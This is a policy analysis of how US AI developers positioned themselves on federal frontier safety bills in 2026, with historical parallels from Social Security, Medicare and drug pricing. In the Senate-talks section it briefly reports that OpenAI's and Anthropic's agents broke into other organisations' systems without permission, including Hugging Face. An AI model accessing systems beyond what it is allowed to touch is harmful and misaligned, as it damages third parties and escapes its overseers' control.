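The sponsors' announcements name no corporate supporters. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), both from Jay Obernolte's office, quote only members of Congress. Support from outside groups appeared elsewhere. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on Capitol Releases, thought outside evaluation would let the government build expertise instead of relying on "exec branch scrambles". Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, applauded a bill based on its idea.

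OpenAI moved towards the bill in September. In a 9 September statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He wrote that OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted, and that it wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the rules OpenAI wanted included testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release. OpenAI also backed a California bill to accredit the organisations that would do such assessments.

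Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) relays Politico's report of 15 September that Lehane had discussed the FRONTIER Act's independent verification mechanism with one of the bill's sponsors at the Capitol the day before. He told reporters that OpenAI had made clear it could support that mechanism. CBS News reported the same day that OpenAI "supports parts of" the bill, and that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

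OpenAI therefore does not count as an endorser of the FRONTIER Act. Its statement goes further than support in principle because it concerns a specific provision of a numbered bill. But neither report quotes Lehane on the suspension power, the penalties or preemption. OpenAI had left a stop power out of its June blueprint, and Lehane's reported remarks in September do not show that the company had changed its position.

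The audits would still burden OpenAI. Its blueprint proposed an annual check on whether a company followed its own framework, plus periodic reviews of a few subjects such as security. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time and tell the government that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. It is unclear whether Lehane accepted all of these details or only the general mechanism.

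According to Diario Libre's headline, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also support compulsory outside audits, but the article includes no statement from either on the bill. It reports that Dario Amodei had voluntarily promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, as Altman then did at OpenAI. According to the article, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also working with OpenAI on a body to oversee AI risks. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on FINRA and probably funded largely by industry. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, so Hassabis could support his own proposal and still object to the bill's version.

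| Organisation | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Supports the outside audits; has not endorsed the whole bill |
| Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; circulated its own draft in October |
| Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| BSA | Welcomed it as a "strong basis" for talks | Unconfirmed |
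| ITI | Supporter, according to Hendrix | Unconfirmed |
| TechNet | "A constructive starting point" | Welcomed it without endorsing it |
| CCIA, NetChoice, SIIA, US Chamber of Commerce | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Hendrix lists BSA, along with ITI, as a supporter of the draft, but BSA itself only welcomed it. The draft offered associations three years of broad preemption and was still open to comment, so a friendly reply had little downside for their members.

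### Objections from both directions

The draft's preemption clause drew opposition within days, including from Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejecting "any attempt to tie the hands of states". The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

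Bullock took the less common position that the draft's federal rules were the best yet proposed but the whole package would do more harm than good, because it would also block state laws not yet written. He would have accepted a one-for-one trade, in which a federal rule on audits replaced only state rules on audits. He predicted that most AI safety groups would then support the bill or stay neutral.

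The July bill came much closer to that trade, but it did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson objected that preemption would start at once while the market for verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support his objection. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, states would immediately lose their power over the three subjects. Large developers would have until January 2028 to publish a federal safety framework. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed the first verifier the day it finished, very large developers could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire one. But developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start.

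Carson also disliked that the ban on state rules had no end date. The draft would have let states step in after three years if the federal rules proved too weak. The narrower scope makes a permanent ban less damaging, but it is still risky when lawmakers know so little about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

His group also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to Commerce. But it would not protect employees fired for doing so, and many violations, such as a false statement to an auditor, are not incidents. Trahan's office had signalled in the summer that it might strengthen the draft's whistleblower section. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, though it is unconfirmed whether another of the eleven bills includes one.

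Carson objected that the bill leaves the first decision about whether a risky model is worth releasing to companies with strong reasons to release it. This applies to every developer, although a very large developer would know that a licensed verifier might later contradict its decision. A large developer below the top tier would face no such check, because its annual auditor would not judge whether the framework was adequate.

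The bill's focus on catastrophe also leaves out the harms most people are likely to encounter. A chatbot that gave one patient dangerous advice, or encouraged one teenager to hurt himself, would fall far below the bill's 50-person threshold. The sponsors mainly left such harms to the states. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but wanted something that could pass in this Congress. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, argued that the process had worked, because critics of the draft had helped produce a better bill. The sponsors are not known to have replied directly to Carson's July objections.

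People who wanted wider preemption had the opposite complaint. When the draft came out, Houchin warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake America. The White House's March framework would have barred states from regulating AI development at all. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act preempts too little, because developers could still face different state rules on training data, watermarks and children's use of chatbots. Houchin cosponsored it anyway. It is unconfirmed whether any of the five developers or their associations publicly asked the sponsors to restore the wider clause.

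### Trahan's rewrite

In September, Obernolte hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and the House could then vote in December on a single bill combining the pieces of the package. It is unconfirmed whether the hearing took place. By then the Democrats had won the House, and Trahan had less need for a Republican partner.

Her rewrite would change the deal the two had agreed on. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December.

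Under such a federal floor, a 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15 days, but a state could still demand a report within 24 hours. If a state gave companies more time but counted many more events as incidents, it would be harder to tell which law was stricter, and lawyers could argue about it for years. Developers would still have the federal duties but would lose most of the certainty that Trahan promised in July, when she spoke of "a single, clear national standard".

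If OpenAI meant what Lehane reportedly said in September, it would still support the outside audits, which the rewritten bill is expected to keep. OpenAI had already proposed reviews of companies' progress towards AI that improves itself, so the new audits should not surprise it. Its blueprint also asked for one national set of rules on frontier risks, but Lehane did not make preemption a condition in the reported part of his remarks. If OpenAI refused to support the same audits in the rewritten bill, that would suggest preemption had been a condition all along.

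Anthropic's latest proposals fit the rewrite best. Eleven days after Trahan released her outline, Dario Amodei called for a federal floor and for limits on using new models to build their successors. Her bill might be weaker than he wants. But Anthropic's October draft would have displaced state laws on much the same subjects as the July bill, so it matters whether the company will now back a numbered bill that does not displace them.

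The associations would find the rewrite hardest to accept. TechNet, BSA and ITI were friendly to a draft that suspended a wide range of state laws, and CCIA campaigns for a single national set of rules. Google also asked for preemption in 2025. None of these groups or companies is known to have reacted publicly to the rewrite, and neither are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. They may have been waiting for the full text.

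## The Senate talks and the test of summer 2026

While the House publicly argued over the FRONTIER Act, Senators John Thune (R-South Dakota), the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) were negotiating a separate AI safety bill in private. That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The talks therefore offer some evidence of how developers treat a bill once the danger behind it has become real. The talks had stalled by 29 September without producing a public text.

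### An unpublished bill

Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on an AI bill before (Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025). At that time both Thune and Cruz wanted light regulation, but by July 2026 they were discussing heavier regulation. Whitford's *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (2026) reports that Klobuchar said at a hearing on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. A photograph published by Lau and colleagues shows that Sam Altman met Cruz at the Capitol on 29 July, but what they discussed is unconfirmed.

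Most public information about the terms comes from a Reuters report of 11 September, which relied on four unnamed people, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist taking part in the negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays their account.

The bill would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required tests because it doesn't specify what a company must do, and it usually leaves a court to decide afterwards whether the company was careful enough. For example, if a developer knew that its model could explain how to make a dangerous virus and added a filter that stopped 95% of such requests, it might later have to show why it was reasonable to release a model that still answered the other 5%. It is unconfirmed who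 could have enforced the duty, or with what penalties.

The government could also have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. If the government could act first, a model might stay off the market while its developer argued the case. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn, the government would have to convince a judge before blocking a model. The Senate aides said negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

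The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, though which ones is unconfirmed. It would have applied only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. Meta and Microsoft may therefore have had less at stake.

The senators had not even settled which dangers the bill would address. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the risks posed by AI systems. A bill that followed Cruz's description might not have covered the break-ins that made AI safety urgent that summer. Klobuchar also insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models. According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests.

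According to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), frontier labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on a draft of the bill by 10 September. Nobody had published the text by 14 September, and there is no sign of a public version by early December. Outsiders therefore can't check a company's praise or criticism against the wording, and companies could publicly offer no more than support in principle.

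### Anthropic's reported objections

The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, unnamed sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet. Newsquawk, a financial news service, summarises the account. Anthropic reportedly pushed for a requirement to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power (an injunction is an order to stop doing something).

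Newsquawk's item is undated, but the headlines beside it are from about 22 October. That is within a week of the leak of Anthropic's own draft bill, and more than three weeks after Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. The senators seem to have come close to a deal in between.

The two objections would have changed the bill in opposite ways. Mandatory disclosure would have made it stricter, although it would have burdened Anthropic less than a company that published little about its models. Removing or limiting the injunction power would have made the bill weaker. Anthropic's June framework had accepted that an agency might block dangerous deployments, with court review as one of several safeguards, so the company took a narrower position than its framework allowed when it opposed an ongoing power for Commerce. How much narrower depends on whether "ongoing" meant that Commerce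 could issue new orders without going back to a judge, or just that the power never expired.

Besides the June export controls, Anthropic was disputing the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Its lawsuits had produced conflicting results in California and Washington, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026). That may have given the company another reason to want a judge involved, though none of the accounts of the Senate talks draws this link.

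Anthropic is not known to have replied directly to Punchbowl's account. The closest statement came a few days earlier from its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, about the leak of the company's own draft. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted Commerce to be able to "ask a federal court to block a model" if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. This is consistent with the objection Punchbowl reported, since the department could only request a block and a judge would decide.

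Cimino also acknowledged that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any AI law that did not also limit regulation by the states or by federal agencies. Anthropic wanted preemption to be narrow, but thought common federal standards made sense for incident reports and public disclosure of tests. It was therefore prepared to give up some state rules to win votes for a federal law. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the federal standard in the draft was too weak to justify the trade. He also worried that by offering such a draft as a starting point, Anthropic had signalled that it would accept a bad compromise.

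### The incidents and the warnings

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents had been involved. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and disclosed three incidents of its own. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The members complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them the information they requested. They asked whether it would publish a full timeline and all the findings of METR, an independent research group reviewing the incidents.

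In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Dario Amodei then published an essay arguing that developers should pace their progress, and several rival chief executives appeared to agree. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a claim from unnamed sources that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the Senate bill. The resignation may have added urgency, but it can't have started the talks, because Klobuchar had announced the bill in July.

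### OpenAI asks Congress to act

OpenAI had set out its views on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, in a post by Lehane. He called the work of Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many provisions of their draft deserved support, but he did not endorse it. He wanted the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models and asked for mandatory audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. He said states should copy one another's basic rules, avoid "mission creep", and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

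OpenAI was more urgent on 9 September, when Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and that Congress should act before it adjourned. OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices the same day, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to Punchbowl, which reviewed the email.

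Lehane did not name a federal bill, which left OpenAI free to back whichever one advanced or to decide later that none set a high enough standard. Five days later he met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to discuss its audits, so the company's interest extended beyond the Senate. But Gold's sources thought only the Senate bill had a chance of passing before 2027. If they were right, calling for quick action mostly meant supporting that bill, which would also have given OpenAI the preemption it had long wanted.

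OpenAI's position had changed most on incident reports. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked for reports only about deployed models. In September Lehane wanted companies to notify victims promptly in writing if a model, during development or evaluation, got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. This closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. But the notice would go to the victim, and OpenAI was still working out which other incidents companies should have to report to the government. A duty to notify also helps only if the developer notices the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI did, and Anthropic took about three months to find its first incident.

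OpenAI had also become more supportive of state laws. It endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent bodies to assess AI risks. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred the federal government to require technical assessments, and in July he had warned against asking states to conduct such reviews at all.

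Other parts of the September position were older. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both openly endorsed an Illinois bill requiring third-party audits before the legislature passed it in May. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) had already called for a federal law requiring CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI therefore supported compulsory audits and testing before the crisis, which made the company more insistent and led it to accept a few duties that it had previously left out.

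OpenAI remained vague on stop powers. Lehane called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and promised that OpenAI would halt systems it could not safeguard, as its own policy required. He did not say that a government official or a court should be able to order a halt. OpenAI supported the Senate talks even though the bill reportedly contained such a power, which suggests that the idea was no longer an obstacle for the company. But the negotiators had not settled how strong the power would be, and OpenAI may have expected a weak one.

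OpenAI had reasons besides safety to sound cooperative that week. Senator Josh Hawley had written to Altman about a planned subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face attack and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October. He called the company's test "reckless". Asking for rules can improve the standing of a company under investigation, and the rules Lehane described would apply equally to its rivals.

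### Doubts about the bill and the end of the talks

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), published on 14 September, reported that OpenAI remained the most supportive of the Senate talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. This differs from the complaint Anthropic reportedly raised in October about the Commerce Department. A developer can hold both views if it wants strict outside checks but distrusts the officials who would act on them. Gold and Wu do not quote Anthropic on the point, and it is unconfirmed which clause worried the company.

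*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had raised her own concerns on 9 September. Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar, although Cantwell was the senior Democrat on his committee and had worked on AI legislation since at least 2024. In October she published a separate framework that would require developers to promptly report loss of control, dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. That list went well beyond the biological and nuclear threats Cruz had mentioned.

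On 16 September, twenty advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), with their minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states require more. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. The reported Senate terms did not meet the third demand, because the bill would have overridden state laws. It is unclear whether they met the first two, because the relevant details remain private. A duty of care can be strict if a regulator writes standards to explain it, but without them each company would mostly decide for itself what counted as careful until somebody sued.

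Thune still sounded hopeful in mid-September, saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump saw no role for Congress in setting guardrails, but on 23 September Thune told Axios that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson was talking about a "partnership" with AI companies.

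Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on 29 September that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He had cancelled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, as Stan reports. Cruz's September account attributes the delay to disagreement among senators, and OpenAI's public support was clearly not enough to produce a deal. Anthropic's reported objections concern a later delay, in October, and the evidence for them comes from Punchbowl's unnamed sources.

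### The White House accord

On the same day, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill on the Senate floor, and Trump signed an accord on AI with six technology executives, none of them from Microsoft. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists them as Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

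In the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to measures such as having both internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text left room for future regulation. Under the accord, no law would penalise a company for ignoring or dismissing its auditor, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a company to answer a licensed verifier's criticism, which the government would also see. In its letter two weeks earlier, ARI had warned that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

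Trump encouraged "self-policing", which suggests that he saw the accord as an alternative to new law. The companies' view is harder to establish because no one has confirmed what any of the six executives said about legislation when they signed. Their statements at other times are better evidence.

On 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane had proposed common industry standards on monitoring models, "with or without government support", but wrote that they would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. Anthropic was still promoting its draft bill in October and published Amodei's outline for a stricter law at the end of November. Neither company publicly treated the accord as a replacement for legislation, but neither used it to press for a particular bill. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's signatures are harder to interpret. A company could sign the accord as a first step towards a law or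 as a way to make one seem unnecessary, and it is unconfirmed whether Google or Meta called for binding frontier safety rules after signing.

### Positions before and after 16 July

The table compares the companies' positions before and after Hugging Face's disclosure, up to early December. "Unconfirmed" means that no public position has been confirmed, though the company may have taken one.

| Company | Bill or proposal | Before 16 July | After 16 July | What changed |
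|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Great American AI Act draft, then the FRONTIER Act | Praised many provisions without endorsing the draft | Supports the outside audits | Support for one part of a text |
| OpenAI | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Unconfirmed | Most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu | Support in principle; no public text |
| OpenAI | Incident-reporting rules | For deployed models | Also notice to victims of break-ins during development or evaluation | Wider support in principle |
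| OpenAI | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Favoured stronger export controls in general | Reportedly quiet in October; reportedly supportive in private in November | No public endorsement of a text |
| Anthropic | Great American AI Act draft, then the FRONTIER Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing known |
| Anthropic | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Unconfirmed | Reportedly wanted public risk disclosure and opposed an ongoing Commerce power | Reported conditions; no public text |
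| Anthropic | Stop power in its own proposals | An agency or court could block deployment | October: only a judge, for imminent catastrophe. November: government could also block training | Narrower, then wider |
| Anthropic | Preemption in its own proposals | Only for a very strong federal law | October: several kinds of state safety law. November: states could exceed federal minimums | Wanted more, then gave it up |
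| Anthropic | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Favoured chip limits; support for these texts unconfirmed | Supports all three | Support for texts |
| Google | Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Not yet introduced | Endorsed | Support for a text |
| Google | FRONTIER Act; Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing known |
| Meta | FRONTIER Act; Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing known |
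| Microsoft | FRONTIER Act; Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing known |

None of the five developers publicly endorsed a whole federal bill that would impose substantial safety duties on itself, either before or after the incidents. The only federal proposals any of them fully endorsed were the chip bills, whose costs fall mainly on chipmakers, and an optional antitrust exemption for companies.

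OpenAI moved furthest on a duty that would apply to itself, going from general praise for a draft to support for a named mechanism in a numbered bill. Anthropic was less consistent. In October, three months after it discovered its own break-ins, its draft made a model harder to stop than its June framework would have. By the end of November it had gone beyond the framework. The incidents alone can't explain both changes, and the election fell between the two changes.

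In May 2026, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to give CAISI early access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI and Anthropic had had such agreements since 2024. Because these agreements were voluntary, they are better evidence of the companies' willingness to be tested than of their support for binding requirements.

A dispute in Massachusetts gives a better idea of Google's position. The state senate was considering making large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts can be right, because an audit can check whether a company followed its own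 rules, whereas an evaluator assessing catastrophic risk may conclude that the rules are too weak. OpenAI wanted the second kind of review required at the federal level. Google may or may not have had the same reason.

### Why the test was only partial

No federal frontier safety bill reached a floor vote in either chamber, so no developer had to choose between a specific bill and no bill. A company that says it expects to support strong legislation faces its first hard decision when leaders schedule a vote and refuse further changes. In September, OpenAI could ask Congress to act quickly while the duty of care, the blocking power and the testing arrangements were still undecided.

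The known harm was also limited. The incidents were break-ins to computer systems, and no public account links them to a death or injury. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are aimed at much larger disasters. After one of those, a company might accept rules it had resisted for years, because the public would demand them, or it might fight harder, because lawmakers would be proposing shutdowns and liability instead of audits.

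The president's opposition makes the companies' statements harder to interpret. Trump could veto a bill, and few people expected Congress to override him, so OpenAI or any other developer could call for binding rules without much risk of having to follow them soon. But his government also grants export licences, buys AI systems and had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore took some risk of losing his goodwill when they publicly asked Congress for rules he disliked. Their statements deserve some credit for that, though less than if he had been ready to sign a bill.

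### After the election

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats clear majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. In January, Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Of the three negotiators, only Klobuchar will be in the majority. If Cantwell, who doubted the talks, becomes chair, she will decide whether the committee takes up the negotiators' bill.

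The new majorities can't pass a law by themselves. If every senator votes, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, with 259 seats, about 31 in a full House. A bill that the president opposes would need far more Republican support than the one that stalled in September. AP reports that by 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones, the question on which Democrats and industry differ most.

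In the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, limits on chip exports have the best chance of passing because Congress can attach them to the defence bill. Cruz said his committee could take up the Senate safety bill in the lame-duck session, but whether he scheduled a markup is unconfirmed. Obernolte hopes for a House vote in December, but that also looks doubtful now that Trahan may advance a rewritten FRONTIER Act without him.

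Some proposals waiting for the new Congress are much tougher than anything the three senators discussed. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September, according to Crowell & Moring. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI has said that AI already accelerates parts of its research, and its agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so developers would want to know how many of the criteria a model must meet. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland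 security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. It is unconfirmed whether any of the five developers has taken a position on either bill.

House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they would lose some of their authority, so developers don't yet know which members they will have to persuade.

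Of the five developers, only Anthropic is known to have published a detailed position on frontier safety legislation since the vote. Amodei's outline of 30 November accepts a federal floor, compulsory testing and a government power to block training. Since the election, OpenAI is known to have commented only on chip exports, which it supports restricting in principle. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI still wants Congress to act before it adjourns, now that waiting until January would probably mean stricter rules and less preemption.

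## What happened to industry positions in earlier US regulatory fights

American companies have sometimes backed laws that they might have been expected to fight. Scholars have long disagreed about whether this support was sincere, and much of the argument concerns the Social Security Act of 1935 and the 1965 law that created Medicare, the health programme for older people. Judging by four later fights, over medicines, climate, tobacco and accounting, sincerity seems to be only a small part of what keeps a company to its position when circumstances change.

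### Employers and Social Security

Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* that a company's stated position often reflects its estimate of what it can get. If a law it dislikes looks certain to pass, the company will praise the mildest version on offer. Someone who later reads only the praise may conclude that the company wanted the law.

The Social Security Act set up national old-age insurance and pushed states to insure workers against unemployment, with payroll taxes funding both. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the bill, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. Several employers who cooperated said some law was inevitable. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), complained privately about a government council of business leaders: "Their disposition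 is to support something which they themselves don't believe in."

Hacker and Pierson also describe how business representatives commonly endorsed the idea of social security, then attacked the details and asked Congress to delay the bill or break it up. The few employers friendly to the bill had little influence on its text either. Groups of employers pushed for three changes, including an exemption for firms with their own pensions, and lost on all three.

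Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, thinks the support was real. In *Varieties of Capitalist Interests*, Swenson (2004) asks why Democrats who depended on money from capitalists passed these reforms. He argues that large firms already paying for pensions and other benefits gained when the law imposed similar costs on competitors with lower costs, and that reformers counted on business eventually supporting the reforms. Hacker and Pierson reply that few firms were in that position in 1935. Outside the railways, private pension plans covered perhaps 5% of the civilian workforce, and most offered little protection.

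Business eventually came to accept Social Security. In a 1939 Fortune survey, only 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal it, though most wanted to change it. Many firms began to subtract federal benefits from the pensions they had promised, so more generous federal benefits saved them money. Yet after the Second World War, the US Chamber of Commerce saw an opportunity and proposed changes that would have crippled the programme. The proposal failed because the Eisenhower administration was not interested.

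Industry support prompted by a threat can fade when the threat does, as the Chamber's did. But once a law is in force, it can also give companies new reasons to support it. Support is therefore fragile before a law passes, and no federal bill on frontier AI safety has passed yet.

### Medicare and a test of sincerity

*The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) lists several reasons why a company or politician might misstate what they want. They may overstate their support for a bill because the likely alternative is worse, or to get into the negotiations. They may back a measure for its long-term political effects. They may also oppose a bill they like in the hope of getting better terms.

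His remedy is to compare what people say before and after a political change, and what they say to different audiences in the same period. Medicare allows both comparisons. Before the election of November 1964, the NAM called the programme "not needed and therefore undesirable", and a Chamber of Commerce witness told Congress that more than 90% of older people already had adequate care. The election then gave Democrats so many seats that Medicare was almost certain to pass. By February 1965 a NAM representative was telling John Byrnes, a senior House Republican, that industry could strongly support his alternative plan. In May the same Chamber witness conceded that some retired people had trouble paying for care. The economy had not changed suddenly in those months, so the election best explains the change in what they said.

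Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, varied his message on Medicare by audience. He told groups of older constituents that the country needed a programme of that kind. He mostly avoided the subject in speeches to business groups in Arkansas, and he did not claim credit for Medicare there even after it passed.

The business side's tactical support backfired. Byrnes had designed his plan for voluntary insurance covering doctors' bills as a rival to the administration's hospital insurance, and he privately conceded that it had no chance. In March 1965 Mills proposed combining the two and adding a third plan, medical aid for the poor, which the American Medical Association had promoted for similar reasons. Opponents who had spent months complaining that the administration's bill covered too little could not easily object. Lawmakers can therefore enact an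 idea that a company endorsed for tactical reasons.

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, rejects this account. He argues that business was deeply divided over Medicare, that many large corporations supported it, and that scholars have confused the official positions of national associations with what companies thought. His evidence includes a 1964 memo in the files of the United Auto Workers on how much the three big carmakers might save. The historian Chapin (2019) sides with him and adds that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members.

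Swenson also objects that Broockman gives no motive for the change of tone in 1965, since nobody was then considering a worse bill. That objection is weak, because in Broockman's account the administration's own bill was the worse alternative, and Byrnes told Republicans in January 1965 that opposing Medicare was "not enough". The point about associations is much stronger, and Broockman acknowledges that the NAM and the Chamber may not have represented all businesses. Anthropic's break with ITI over chip exports recently showed how far a member's view can be from its association's.

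### The drug makers' exchange of 2009

Drug makers' support for President Obama's health reform was closer to an open trade than anything AI developers have done. In June 2009 their trade association, PhRMA, agreed with the White House and Max Baucus, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, to contribute $80 billion over ten years, partly by halving the price of brand-name drugs for many older people who had reached a gap in their Medicare coverage. In return, the administration would resist attempts in Congress to take more from the industry. Drug makers particularly wanted to stop Medicare from negotiating prices.

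The parties published no signed contract, and the deal soon came under strain because House Democrats wanted larger savings. The White House affirmed the deal in August after the industry asked for reassurance, according to a New York Times report that Broockman cites. The House still passed a bill in November that would have let the government negotiate prices, but the Affordable Care Act, which Obama signed in March 2010, did not allow this.

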